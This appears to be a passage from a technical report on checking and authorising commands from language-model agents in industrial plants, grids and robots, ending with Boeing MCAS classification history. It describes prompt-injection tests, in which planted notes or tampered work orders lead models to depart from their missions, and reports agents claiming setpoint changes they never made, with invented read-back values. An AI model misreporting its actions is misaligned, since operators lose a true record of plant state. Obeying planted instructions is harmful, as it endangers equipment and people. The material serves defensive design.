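The arrangement also depends on who holds the credentials. The example reactor's control system should accept feed setpoints from the checker's account and refuse them from any account the agent can use. If the agent still has a working engineering login, it can send commands without going through the checker.

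### Form, limits and predicted effect

Suppose the agent asks to set the feed to 200 per cent of normal. A checker can test this request in three ways:

| Check | Question | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Does the feed setpoint exist, and is "200 per cent" a valid value for it? | Any bad command in the right format |
| Limits | Is 200 per cent within the permitted range, and is the step small enough? | A change within the limits that is dangerous today |
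| Predicted effect | From the current readings, where would the temperature and the balance point go? | Anything that the simulation leaves out |

Checks on form and limits take almost no time, so an agent can have many attempts. Simulation takes longer, so Vyas and colleagues recommend fewer attempts and more specific feedback on which limit the proposal broke, by how much and on which actuator. The drawback is that a misled agent learns exactly how far it can go, information it would not be given under NE 178.

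*OperAItor* compared five checking methods on its simulated plant, using the same 20 fault scenarios each time. The simplest tested only the form of a command and whether its values were in range. Another asked the same language model to judge its own proposal in a second call. A third simulated the next 30 minutes on a copy of the plant. The rule-based method tested the evidence, the hazard, the agent's authority and the required procedure, and the last method added a simulation to those rules. The plant stopped in this many scenarios, compared with 18 without an agent:

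| Check | GPT-5 nano, deciding every few minutes | GPT-5 nano, deciding once per fault | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding once per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and range only | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Language model as judge | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Each scenario ran only once per method, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The checks seem to have helped most when the model was weak or kept intervening. Two other small models produced seven or eight stops whichever check they had. Using a language model as the judge gave worse results in two of the three columns, which is another reason to prefer conventional software.

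Range checks alone are not enough. In one scenario, a tank was leaking, and an agent whose commands went through only the simplest check lowered the tank's level setpoint. The command was valid and in range, but it drained the tank faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. The method that simulated each proposal cut the feed rate and reduced the demand on the tank, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

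### Live runs in a Korean dry room

*Narrow and Deep* tested a checker on the dry-room plant itself, at a Korean energy research institute. Every command from the agent went through a single program, which asked these questions in order:

1. Is the setpoint on the list that this run allows?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change meet the plant's own limits on automated changes (absolute value, step size, hourly and cumulative change, waiting time)?

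If the command passed, the program wrote the value, read it back from the controller and logged the result. It also logged refusals. Checking for recent human action is a good idea for any plant, because it stops an agent from reversing a change that an operator has just made for reasons the agent may not know.

In each run, the agent was allowed to change one setpoint. It knew its goal but had to learn from refusals which setpoint it could change and how far.

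| | Humidity task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into the band from −24 to −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, give or take 0.3 °C |
| Permitted setpoint | Humidity, 3 to 7 per cent | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs that reached the band | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time from the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

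The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. The two failed runs started with the chamber still warm from other people's daytime experiments, so it is unclear whether the target was within reach.

The program refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one made too large a change in a single step. Many of the refused commands were not obviously dangerous. Eleven would have changed the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. An agent that knows a plant well will try everything connected to its goal, so the program has to block some actions that the agent knows how to take.

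The cumulative limit let the chamber enter the band but not reach its middle. The chamber warms by at most 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint, so a limit of 3 °C allowed a rise of about 0.5 °C. In one run the agent kept requesting increases after reaching the limit, and the run ended after five consecutive refusals.

These results support the design, but the runs tested only part of the checker. The refusals all came from the list of allowed setpoints, the cumulative limit and the step size. The check for recent human action had nothing to block because no human wrote to the plant during the runs. The runs also covered only one plant, and a wrong humidity setting there is far less serious than a wrong feed rate on a reactor.

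The agents controlled the plant more reliably than they reported their actions. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent sent no command for over three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. On a reactor, an operator who relied on such a report might believe that the agent had already reduced the feed. The record of what happened should therefore come from the checker's log.

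### Checking a proposal against the piping diagram

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a four-layer design that keeps the language model further from the equipment. The model works only in the Monitor layer, which can observe but not act. Deterministic programs verify and execute proposals, and make the safety-critical decisions in doing so.

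The verification program works from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing that shows how pipes, valves and sensors connect. It treats the drawing as a network and asks four questions about each proposal. On the example reactor, they would look like this:

- Does the named item exist? This catches a request to open a valve that the model has invented.
- Can anything move it? A thermometer has a label like a valve's, but nobody can open it.
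- Does the command fit the item's fail state, the position it takes when it loses power? A coolant valve might open and a feed valve close.
- What lies downstream? Closing a valve on a shared cooling pipe also affects whatever else that pipe supplies.

A separate list forbids particular actions in each scenario. Schall gave the checker 43 deliberately faulty proposals, and it caught them all. Schall also ran a language model 50 times in five simulated scenarios, three of them from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in chemical engineering. The model proposed something unsafe in 10 to 70 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario, and the checker stopped every proposal that was structurally invalid or on the forbidden list.

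The result covers only those failure types. A deterministic program will always catch an error that somebody has correctly written a rule for, so a perfect score on such errors mainly confirms that the code works. A piping diagram doesn't include how much heat a reaction gives off, so nobody can tell from it that doubling the feed lowers the balance point to 98 °C. The program would catch that error only if somebody had already put it on the forbidden list.

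In *OperAItor*'s offline test, a scripted agent made predefined bad proposals in 20 cases, and the rules blocked 12. The test was a demonstration, not a measure of reliability, but it suggests that such rules may not block every bad proposal.

Schall's wide range shows how much a plant would be relying on the checker. If a model proposes something unsafe in most runs of one scenario but in few runs of another, a good trial in one part of a plant is weak evidence about the rest.

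### Simulating each command on a power grid

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) checks commands by their predicted physical effect. Its agent helps run an electricity transmission network and has no credentials for the equipment. The threat is an attacker who controls some of the text the agent reads. For example, a tampered work order might tell the agent to open a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The command would be correctly formatted, but it could cut off part of the network or overload the remaining lines.

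The agent can adjust a generator, open a branch (a line or transformer), disconnect a limited share of the demand at one point, or do nothing. The checker releases a command a in grid state x according to this rule:

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) ∈ S, and 0 otherwise

Here f̂(x, a) is the state that the simulation predicts after the command, and S is the set of acceptable states. In an acceptable state, the network remains connected, every branch and generator is within its limits, and disconnected demand is within one budget for the whole network and another for critical customers.

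To predict the flows, the checker uses a standard approximation called DC power flow:

p = AᵀBAθ and f = BAθ

The vector p holds the power entering or leaving the network at each connection point, A records which points each branch joins, and B holds each branch's electrical properties. The checker solves the first equation for the voltage angles θ, then uses them to calculate the branch flows f. If any flow is too high, the grid stays as it is, and an operator or a separately certified controller receives a list of the violated limits.

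Rafy proves that no released command can lead to a state outside S under three assumptions: every request passes through the checker, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the simulation's predictions are exact. A plant can meet the first two through its credentials and wiring, but no plant can fully satisfy the third.

The test used a standard model grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 branches. Rafy had to invent the branch ratings because the standard grid does not include binding ones. A random generator stood in for the language model. It chose unsafe commands 84 per cent of the time in 500 "attacked" trials and 6 per cent of the time in 500 ordinary ones. These rates were settings, so they do not measure how easily an attacker could mislead a real agent.

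| Method | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials | Time per command (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 421 | 0.31 ms |
| Form only | 421 | 0.48 ms |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 | 0.41 ms |
| Simulated effect | 0 | 0.44 ms |

The form check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was in the correct format. The text filter missed disguised instructions and those hidden in retrieved documents. The simulation checked only what the command would do, so it did not need to recognise the attack. It also blocked no safe commands and took a median of 0.18 ms.

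The zero is less impressive than it looks, as Rafy acknowledges. The same simulation that approved the commands also decided which ones counted as unsafe, so the test could show only that the software followed its own rules. A second experiment, in which the real grid differed from the checker's model, is more informative:

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands accepted when demand readings were wrong by up to this much | Unsafe commands accepted when branch ratings were really this much lower |
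|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.9 per cent | 10.2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 16.9 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 5.6 per cent | 30.1 per cent |

Errors in demand partly cancelled out because some readings were too high and others too low, but overstated ratings all pushed in the same direction. A rating error of only 5 per cent let through one in ten unsafe commands, the same miss rate that the worked example assumed for a human approver.

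### When the model of the plant is wrong

The same problem would affect a checker on the example reactor. Suppose the checker calculates the balance point for a clean reactor and accepts any feed that keeps that point at 100 °C or above, which allows up to about 1.8 times the normal feed. If deposits have reduced the cooling capacity by 30 per cent, the true balance point at that feed is about 94 °C, so the trip at 95 °C would act only after full cooling was no longer enough.

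Engineers could build in a margin by always assuming 30 per cent less cooling, but the checker would then refuse any feed above about 1.2 times normal, even on a clean reactor. Measuring the deposits indirectly is probably better. A fouled reactor needs more coolant to stay at 80 °C, so a widening gap between the expected and measured coolant flow should tighten the limit or suspend the agent's permission. Vyas and colleagues recommend a similar check for slow changes, in which software compares the plant's actual path with the predicted one after the command has gone through.

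In a fouled reactor, a simulation that assumes clean equipment will miss the same dangerous changes as the hard limit. Engineers therefore can't multiply the two checks' failure probabilities to calculate the combined risk unless the simulation uses a measured cooling capacity.

### Old readings and missing hazards

A correct model can still give the wrong answer if its inputs are out of date. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of the company STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. The robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, which includes 0.3 metres before the brakes respond, 0.45 metres of braking and a margin of 0.2 metres. If a pallet blocks the robot's view and only 0.8 metres of floor can be relied on to be clear, the checker should refuse the move. The checker would allow the move if it used an old map that showed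 an empty aisle. It therefore has to test whether its readings are recent and consistent before it tests the command.

The plant can also change after the check. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that decides to restart a conveyor just as an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. In the paper's experiments, a check on a copy of the plant's state always left a gap in which it could miss a pause, from a few milliseconds to more than 100 milliseconds after the command.

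Only a check inside the controller, in the same cycle that carries out the command, closed the gap between checking and acting. In one version, the command carries a number identifying the plant state the decision relied on, and the controller refuses the command if the plant's number has since changed. A gap of a tenth of a second hardly matters on a reactor that takes minutes to heat up, but somebody near a conveyor or an excavator could be hurt in that time. A human approval can go out of date in the same way, over minutes instead of milliseconds.

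Some hazards are missing from the rules. Rafy's simulation covers one command at a time and leaves out voltage limits, stability and cascading failures. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that blocking unsafe individual actions does not make the whole task safe, partly because agents find other unsafe routes after a refusal. Cumulative limits help against a series of small steps, but only for the quantities that designers chose to track.

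A simulation that covers too short a time can also miss a hazard. On the example reactor, a 1 per cent increase in feed with the coolant valve stuck takes nearly two hours to trigger the alarm. A 30-minute simulation would show the reactor only about 0.3 °C warmer, and the checker would accept the change. In Misra and colleagues' design, the plant's own profile or the checker's settings fix the time span, so the agent can't shorten it. For this reactor, the time span would need to be several hours.

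### Delay

Rafy's check takes less than a millisecond because it solves one small set of linear equations, while *OperAItor* simulates 30 minutes of a much more detailed plant. With GPT-5 nano, the average decision took about 8 seconds when the software checked only form and range, 28 seconds with rules and 118 seconds with simulation. These times include the agent's computation and any retries. With Qwen3 8B, a small model running on local hardware, decisions took 336 seconds with simulation and 398 seconds with rules and simulation.

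The example reactor has about five minutes between the alarm and the trip, so an agent that began deciding at the alarm and needed 336 seconds would be too late. *OperAItor* hides this risk by pausing the clock. A plant can reduce the delay by using a simple heat-balance calculation during emergencies, or by simulating likely responses, such as starting the standby pump, in advance. *From Detection to Action* (2026) found that simulation caught infeasible recovery actions on a mixing unit and a reactor, and concluded that industrial use would require models running on site and a deterministic fallback.

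### What still needs a person

A checker can take over calculations and lookups from the approver, such as comparing a feed rate with its limit, calculating the balance point and looking for open permits on a pump. It does this as reliably for the thousandth request as for the first. These checks are enough for actions in the bounded tier. The checker can also reject requests that fail them before they reach an approver, who then has fewer to read.

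For a large feed change on the reactor, a person should still approve the command after the checker has accepted it. The checker's model and the hard limit may both miss the same problem, and the approver may know that the cooling has been poor all week. The plant could reconsider the need for approval once the checker uses measured cooling capacity and has passed tests with deliberately wrong models. Rafy's checker did not pass such tests when the errors were larger.

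People also have to judge things that the checker can't test. Rafy notes that checking a command's consequences does not establish whether the operator's objective is legitimate. An attacker could use an agent to cut production by a few per cent every day without breaking any limits. The control system may also lack information, for example if a fitter has opened a pump without a permit.

A refused command may need a person's attention, because blocking a command during a fault can do more harm than releasing it. *OperAItor*'s rule-based checker sends no new command after four failed proposals, whereas its simulation-based checker can send the best of the four if that is predicted to do better than no action. Misra and colleagues treat holding, verifying and escalating as valid answers. In the four scenarios where no single action could save the plant, the right answer was to escalate, which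 required someone to be there to respond.

Finally, someone needs to be responsible for the checker's rules. Raising its maximum feed from 105 to 130 per cent has the same effect as approving every feed increase within that range, so the change should go through change review. The agent's account should not be able to edit the rules, the plant model or the log.

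## Keeping an approval tied to the action approved

A person or a checker approves one command at one moment, but the equipment carries it out later. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk AI actions, lists what can go wrong in between: evidence expires, the operating state changes, somebody replaces the policy, or the action itself changes. Suppose an operator approves raising the example reactor's feed to 110 per cent of normal:

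| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The plant | The coolant pump stops before the new setpoint takes effect |
| The permission | A supervisor withdraws it because the laboratory wants to retest the raw material |
| The command | The agent uses the approval to send 150 per cent |

Few approvals go out of date within seconds, but many do while they wait for a person. D'Agati and colleagues, whose work on stopped conveyors showed why the last check belongs inside the controller, also studied the event log of a job shop, a factory that makes varied parts in small batches. They counted how often an idle machine would have started other work before a command to it arrived:

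| Delay before the command | Decisions spread evenly over idle time | Decisions made as soon as the machine falls idle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.13 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 30 minutes | 3.0 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 1 hour | 5.4 per cent | 43 per cent |

These rates come from a single factory, and the gap between the columns shows how much they depend on when people or agents decide. Still, a plant shouldn't leave an approval open for an hour.

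The simplest remedy is to make approvals expire after a fixed time. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) instead estimates how long each approval will last by dividing the process's distance from its limit by its recent rate of change. If an approval holds only while a reactor is below 84 °C, and the reactor is at 81 °C and rising by 0.1 °C a minute, the estimate is 30 minutes. But if the cooling fails, the reactor passes 84 °C in just over four minutes, so the plant still has to recheck the temperature when the command takes effect.

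In five simulated computer systems, 3.4 to 24.7 per cent of correct approvals had become wrong eight simulation steps later. Using the estimate reduced this to between 0 and 1.8 per cent, though some of the reduction may come from refusing more commands.

### Safe and authorised

A command can be safe even though nobody with authority asked for it. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has to take a package to Room 101. A sign on the way says that the destination is now Room 103. The robot can get there without hitting anything or going too fast, so a safety check accepts the new route, even though the user asked for Room 101.

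AuthGuard-R, a checking program for robots that language models direct, therefore applies two separate tests:

execute(s, a, t) = 1 if S(s, a) = 1 and a ∈ Π_M(s, t), and 0 otherwise

Here S(s, a) is 1 if action a is safe in state s, and Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that the user's mission M permits in that state at time t. Predicting a command's effect can show whether the action is safe, but not whether the mission permits it.

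On the example plant, the agent might read in a maintenance log that the customer now wants the product made at 78 °C. That setpoint is harmless and would pass a heat-balance check, but the batch may be unsellable. Conversely, an operator with full authority can approve a feed increase without knowing that deposits have reduced the cooling.

Because the sign may be genuine, the robot should stop and ask. The user can then issue a new mission for Room 103.

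### A signed mission

In AuthGuard-R, software turns the operator's request into a structured record called a mission. The operator checks the record and signs it with a secret key. The signature stops matching if anybody alters the record afterwards. A mission for the feed change might contain these fields:

| Field | On the reactor | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The shift supervisor | The agent issuing its own mission |
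| Machine | This reactor's feed controller | Use of the approval on another reactor |
| Actions and objects | Change the feed setpoint, using material from tank 1 | A change of temperature, or feed from tank 2 |
| Limits | At most 110 per cent of normal | A larger increase |
| Conditions | Coolant pump running, trip in service | Execution after the plant has changed |
| Expiry | 14:30 | Execution on the next shift |
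| One-time number | Valid for this mission only | Reuse of the mission after it is complete |
| Version | 1 | Use of an old copy after a revision |

The one-time number works only as long as the system keeps a record of which missions it has completed. If staff restore the server from yesterday's backup, a mission completed since then may become valid again.

AuthGuard-R also records where each value in a proposed command came from. An authenticated operator or supervisor can set a destination, and a trusted sensor can update the robot's position. Text from a camera, speech, retrieved documents and the model's own output can describe the world or suggest actions, but can't change the mission. In the reactor example, the 78 °C figure would carry the label "retrieved document", and the program would reject it even if it looked sensible.

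Chepuri and Srivastava tested the program in 240 trials. In each, they gave a language model a mission and then planted an instruction to depart from it, for example in a printed note or an audio transcript. The models followed the planted instruction this often:

| Model | Fixed wording | Wording adapted to the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

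That makes 109 unauthorised actions, and AuthGuard-R rejected them all. The trials were preliminary, with no physical or simulated robot, and both models were well behind the best of 2026. Once software has translated a command into a standard form, comparing it with the mission is simple, so the perfect score is less informative than the difference between the models. If a plant replaces its agent's model, the share of successful attacks could change severalfold, which is a good reason to keep the authorisation check outside the model.

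An early run exposed a more serious weakness. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had encoded that condition, so the program accepted a return it should have rejected. It rejected the same action once the condition was added. A signature protects what the operator signed even if it contains mistakes.

### Which changes should cancel an approval

Office software has the same problem. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats an approval as a right to produce one specific result once, so approval to pay an invoice lapses if somebody then blocks the supplier. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) replayed 42 scripted cases in which 15 approvals later became invalid. Their system held 14 of those actions in time and compensated for the other afterwards. Compensating afterwards is harder in a plant, which can't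 take raw material back out of a reaction the way a company can often recover a payment.

Checking that the conditions for an approval still hold when the command takes effect misses changes that were made and then undone. Suppose an operator stops the reactor's feed, a technician connects a new delivery of raw material, and the operator restarts the feed. Every reading may match what the approver saw, although the approver approved the command for the old material.

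D'Agati and colleagues tested this with an emulated conveyor that an operator paused and restarted while a command was on its way. A controller that checked only the current state carried out 582 of 2,000 such commands. When each command also included a version number for the state it relied on, the controller carried out none of 2,000, because the pause had changed the number.

If a change in any of the controller's variables advanced the number, between 37 and 100 per cent of valid commands failed, depending on how fast the other variables moved. If only a change in the conveyor's state advanced it, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands at any speed.

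Constantly varying readings need a further refinement. In a replay of data from a hydraulic test rig, a command that required the pressure to stay below a threshold failed 37 per cent of the time, although the pressure never crossed it. The solution was to advance the number only when the condition changed between true and false. For the feed increase, the number would advance if the temperature crossed 84 °C, the pump started or stopped, or the delivery changed, but not if the temperature drifted from 80.1 to 80.2 °C.

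A stop command needs different treatment. D'Agati and colleagues let it through without checking its conditions, and it also cancels every earlier command to the same equipment. When the stop didn't cancel earlier commands, a restart command still waiting for its check went out after the stop in 238 of 330 trials. This happened in no trials when the stop did cancel them. On the reactor, an approved feed increase still in a queue could reopen a feed that the agent had just closed if the stop didn't cancel it. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system for robots, similarly numbers each permission to move, so commands queued before a pause can't take effect when the robot is allowed to move again.

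These tests used software controllers with no physical equipment attached. On a second, industrial controller, about one in six commands acted on a paused line when the controller made no check of its own. With either kind of check, none of 180 commands did.

### A lease for one excavator movement

A feed setpoint changes in an instant, but an excavator takes many seconds to swing round and tip out its load, and permission can end halfway. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, simulated a 30-tonne excavator that takes instructions from a language model, and tied its authorisation to each movement in five steps:

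1. **Approval.** Trusted software turns the requested action into an exact movement, then checks that the destination is permitted and the machine can carry out the movement.
2. **Lease.** The software issues a token that works once. It contains digital fingerprints of the action, the movement, the machine's position and the site rules, along with an expiry time and the distance that the joints may drift before the start.
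3. **Dispatch.** Just before the start, the software compares every fingerprint, rechecks the permission against the current rules and measures the joints. It locks the permission records while it does so, then uses up the lease and starts the movement.
4. **Supervision.** Every 10 milliseconds, the software checks whether anybody has withdrawn the permission or changed the rules, whether the permission has expired, and whether the arm has strayed too far from its planned path.
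5. **Controlled stop.** If any of these has happened, the software ends the action and brings the machine to rest. Continuing requires a new lease.

The allowance for drift is necessary. In the tests with a loaded bucket, the joints had moved by up to 0.2 degrees before each of the 52 delayed starts. A rule requiring the exact approved position would have blocked every one of them, while the lease allowed about 6 degrees of movement.

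Heydari Shahna and colleagues first tested the checks without moving the excavator, on 552 attack cases and 120 legitimate ones. The full system dispatched no unauthorised command and admitted every legitimate one, though 48 of the attacks would have produced no unauthorised dispatch even without checks. When the system ran the full checks only at approval, and at dispatch checked only that the token was genuine, unexpired and unused, it dispatched 120 unauthorised commands.

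They then closed the dump site at ten different moments while the excavator was already moving, in four digging conditions:

| Response to the closure | Most soil dumped in the closed site | Peak load on the swing motor when stopping mid-swing |
|---|---|---|
| None after dispatch | 1.23 m³ | Does not apply |
| Freeze the arm's target position | 0.24 m³ | 102 per cent of its nominal limit |
| Controlled stop | 0.33 m³ | 74 per cent |

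The first figure is a full bucket of soil. With supervision, no soil landed in the site if the site closed before the bucket began to tip. If the site closed later, some soil was already in the air and more fell during the stop.

The controlled stop follows a curve for each of the four joints:

u(τ) = c₀ + c₁τ + c₂τ² + c₃τ³ + c₄τ⁴ + c₅τ⁵

Here u is the joint angle and τ the time since the stop began. The six constants are set so that the curve starts with the joint's planned position, speed and acceleration, and ends at a chosen position with zero speed and acceleration. The software tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds and uses the shortest one within the machine's limits. It also curls the bucket upwards. Without this, up to 0.51 m³ of material fell in the closed site.

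Freezing the target spilled less soil but stopped the machine much more roughly. It pushed the swing motor to its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the machine swung back by as much as 25 degrees. The controlled stop limited this backswing to 0.05 degrees. If people work near the excavator, the extra soil spilled by the controlled stop is probably the smaller risk.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues did all of this in simulation, and paused the excavator while the software calculated how to stop it. The calculation took a median of 142 milliseconds, or about 14 supervision periods, during which a real machine would keep moving. Software could avoid much of the delay by preparing the next stop in advance.

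### Stopping a moving load

Withdrawing an agent's permission does not by itself stop a machine that is already moving. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) treat withdrawing permission and stopping the machine as separate decisions. They give the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If the robot let go when it lost its authority, the withdrawal would cause the injury it was supposed to prevent. They propose that the robot slow down, bring the patient to a supported position and call a qualified person, then make a controlled stop if nobody responds in time. They reserve immediate stops for dangers such as a collision. They have not tested this sequence.

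The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, slowing to a stop and then cutting the power, and slowing to a stop with the power left on. None is always the safest. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that cutting the power may release a load, and that freezing a walking robot in mid-stride may make it fall.

The choice therefore has to be made before the action starts. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) labels each skill of a household robot in advance as interruptible at any time, interruptible at the next safe point, or not interruptible. It uses the labels to fit new instructions into a task, but a plant could use similar ones when withdrawing permission. A trip has to work whatever the agent is doing, even during an action labelled "not interruptible".

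For the example plant, the hazard-study team might define these stops:

| Action in progress | What happens when permission ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the feed in steps | The feed returns to its last approved value | A half-finished increase still reduces the margin |
| Starting the standby coolant pump | The start finishes, and an operator decides what to do next | The reactor may need the cooling |
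| Loading a new control program | The old program keeps running until the new one is complete | A mixture of the two could do anything |

### A half-completed feed

Suppose an operator approves adding 1,000 kg of raw material to the reactor over an hour, and a supervisor withdraws the approval after 36 minutes, when 600 kg has gone in. Freezing the equipment, which spilled the least soil from the excavator, is the worst choice here because the feed valve would stay open and nothing would stop the flow at 1,000 kg.

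Shutting everything down is also dangerous. Suppose the unreacted raw material can still release 200,000 kJ. Without cooling, that heat would warm the contents by 20 °C and take the reactor from 80 °C past its trip point.

The safe stop is to close the feed valve and leave the temperature control running until the raw material has reacted. Withdrawing permission for the feed must therefore not stop the cooling, including any standby pump the agent has started. Before disabling the agent's account, staff need to check that no cooling task depends on it. This stop is specific to this reactor, since the one in *OperAItor* relies partly on its feed for cooling.

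If the operator restarts the addition by approving the original request again, the agent will add another 1,000 kg, for a total of 1,600 kg. The new approval should cover only the remaining 400 kg, calculated from the flow meter reading rather than the agent's report, since agents have reported setpoint changes they never made.

An approval can also expire during an action. If it ends at 14:30 and the agent starts the hour-long feed at 14:00, the result is the same as a withdrawal. The software should refuse to start an action that can't finish before its approval expires. It could also split the feed into four additions of 250 kg, each with its own approval, and wait after each one until most of the material has reacted. If permission then ended during an addition, the reactor would contain much less unreacted material.

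## How changes have been put in too low a class

An approval can match an action exactly and still be too weak, if somebody put the action in too low a class to begin with. Industry and its regulators have decades of experience with this problem. There are at least five routes by which a change can escape the review it should have had, shown here on the example reactor:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
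| Renaming the change | An engineer logs a new control calculation as "sensor maintenance" |
| Splitting it | The plant raises the feed by 10 per cent nine times, with a separate review each time |
| Using a less guarded setting | Somebody edits the recorded strength of the raw material instead of the feed setpoint |
| Claiming a special state | The trip setting goes up "for the trial", and the trial has no end date |
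| Moving the baseline or the table | Each review compares the new feed with last month's feed instead of the original design |

All of these misclassifications can happen without bad faith. Each of the nine feed increases lowers the balance point by less than 2 °C, which a careful reviewer might accept, but together they lower it from 110 °C to 95 °C, the trip setting.

### MCAS as an addition to speed trim

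The best-documented case of renaming comes from aviation. In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its 737 instead of designing a new airliner. The engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

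Much of the evidence about the name comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In May 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. The minutes record a worry that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group agreed to use the name only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, accepted the plan.

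The description was technically accurate, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly mentioned it by name to regulators and described it as new. The committee acknowledged that Boeing had described MCAS as new in some of the information it gave the FAA.

The name still seems to have affected the review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through disconnected groups. The team believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have required an issue paper, a document that settles how a manufacturer will show compliance on an unusual point. The 737 MAX had 88 issue papers, but none was specifically about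 MCAS.

### A hazard rating that relied on the pilots

Aircraft manufacturers rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counteract it and, if it continued, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure.

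Boeing tested an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings it would set off. On the accident flights, these included a shaking control column and disagreeing speed and altitude readings.

Boeing would have chosen a different rating if it had assumed that safeguards fail, as a hazard study does when it sets consequence levels. The safeguard here was the pilots' response. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing recorded this internally but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. Under FAA guidance, no single component's failure should lead to a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would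 have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor.

A second shortcut resembles the extra factors that some analysts add to a layer of protection analysis. For an MCAS failure rated "hazardous", the probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Boeing's analysis included a factor of 1 in 1,000 for the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so the equipment's failure probability could be as high as 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not a standard way to show compliance.

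### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test flights showed poor handling near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took both figures from Boeing's design documents.

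The increase mattered because pilots need time to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a 0.6-degree movement would end after about two seconds, within the four seconds Boeing allowed for a pilot to respond. A 2.5-degree movement takes about nine seconds. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot corrected it, so the limit applied to each movement, not to the total. On the first accident flight, it activated more than 20 times.

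Boeing only partly reconsidered the hazard after the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's system safety analysis was based on an earlier version of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing did not revise the analysis because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later versions, one of which went into the certified aircraft. The certification plans did not describe the extension to lower speeds either.

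The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the March 2016 change and that the rating stayed the same. Boeing also told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider range many times, and that FAA staff had seen it in flight tests. But the simulator evaluation relied on the same assumptions about pilots as before, although MCAS now had about four times as much authority.

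On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not determine whether the pilot knew, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

### Replacement in kind

A change can also escape review because nobody recognises it as a change. The US process safety rule exempts replacements in kind, so a plant does not need a formal review for every new gasket. But two parts can look the same and meet different specifications.

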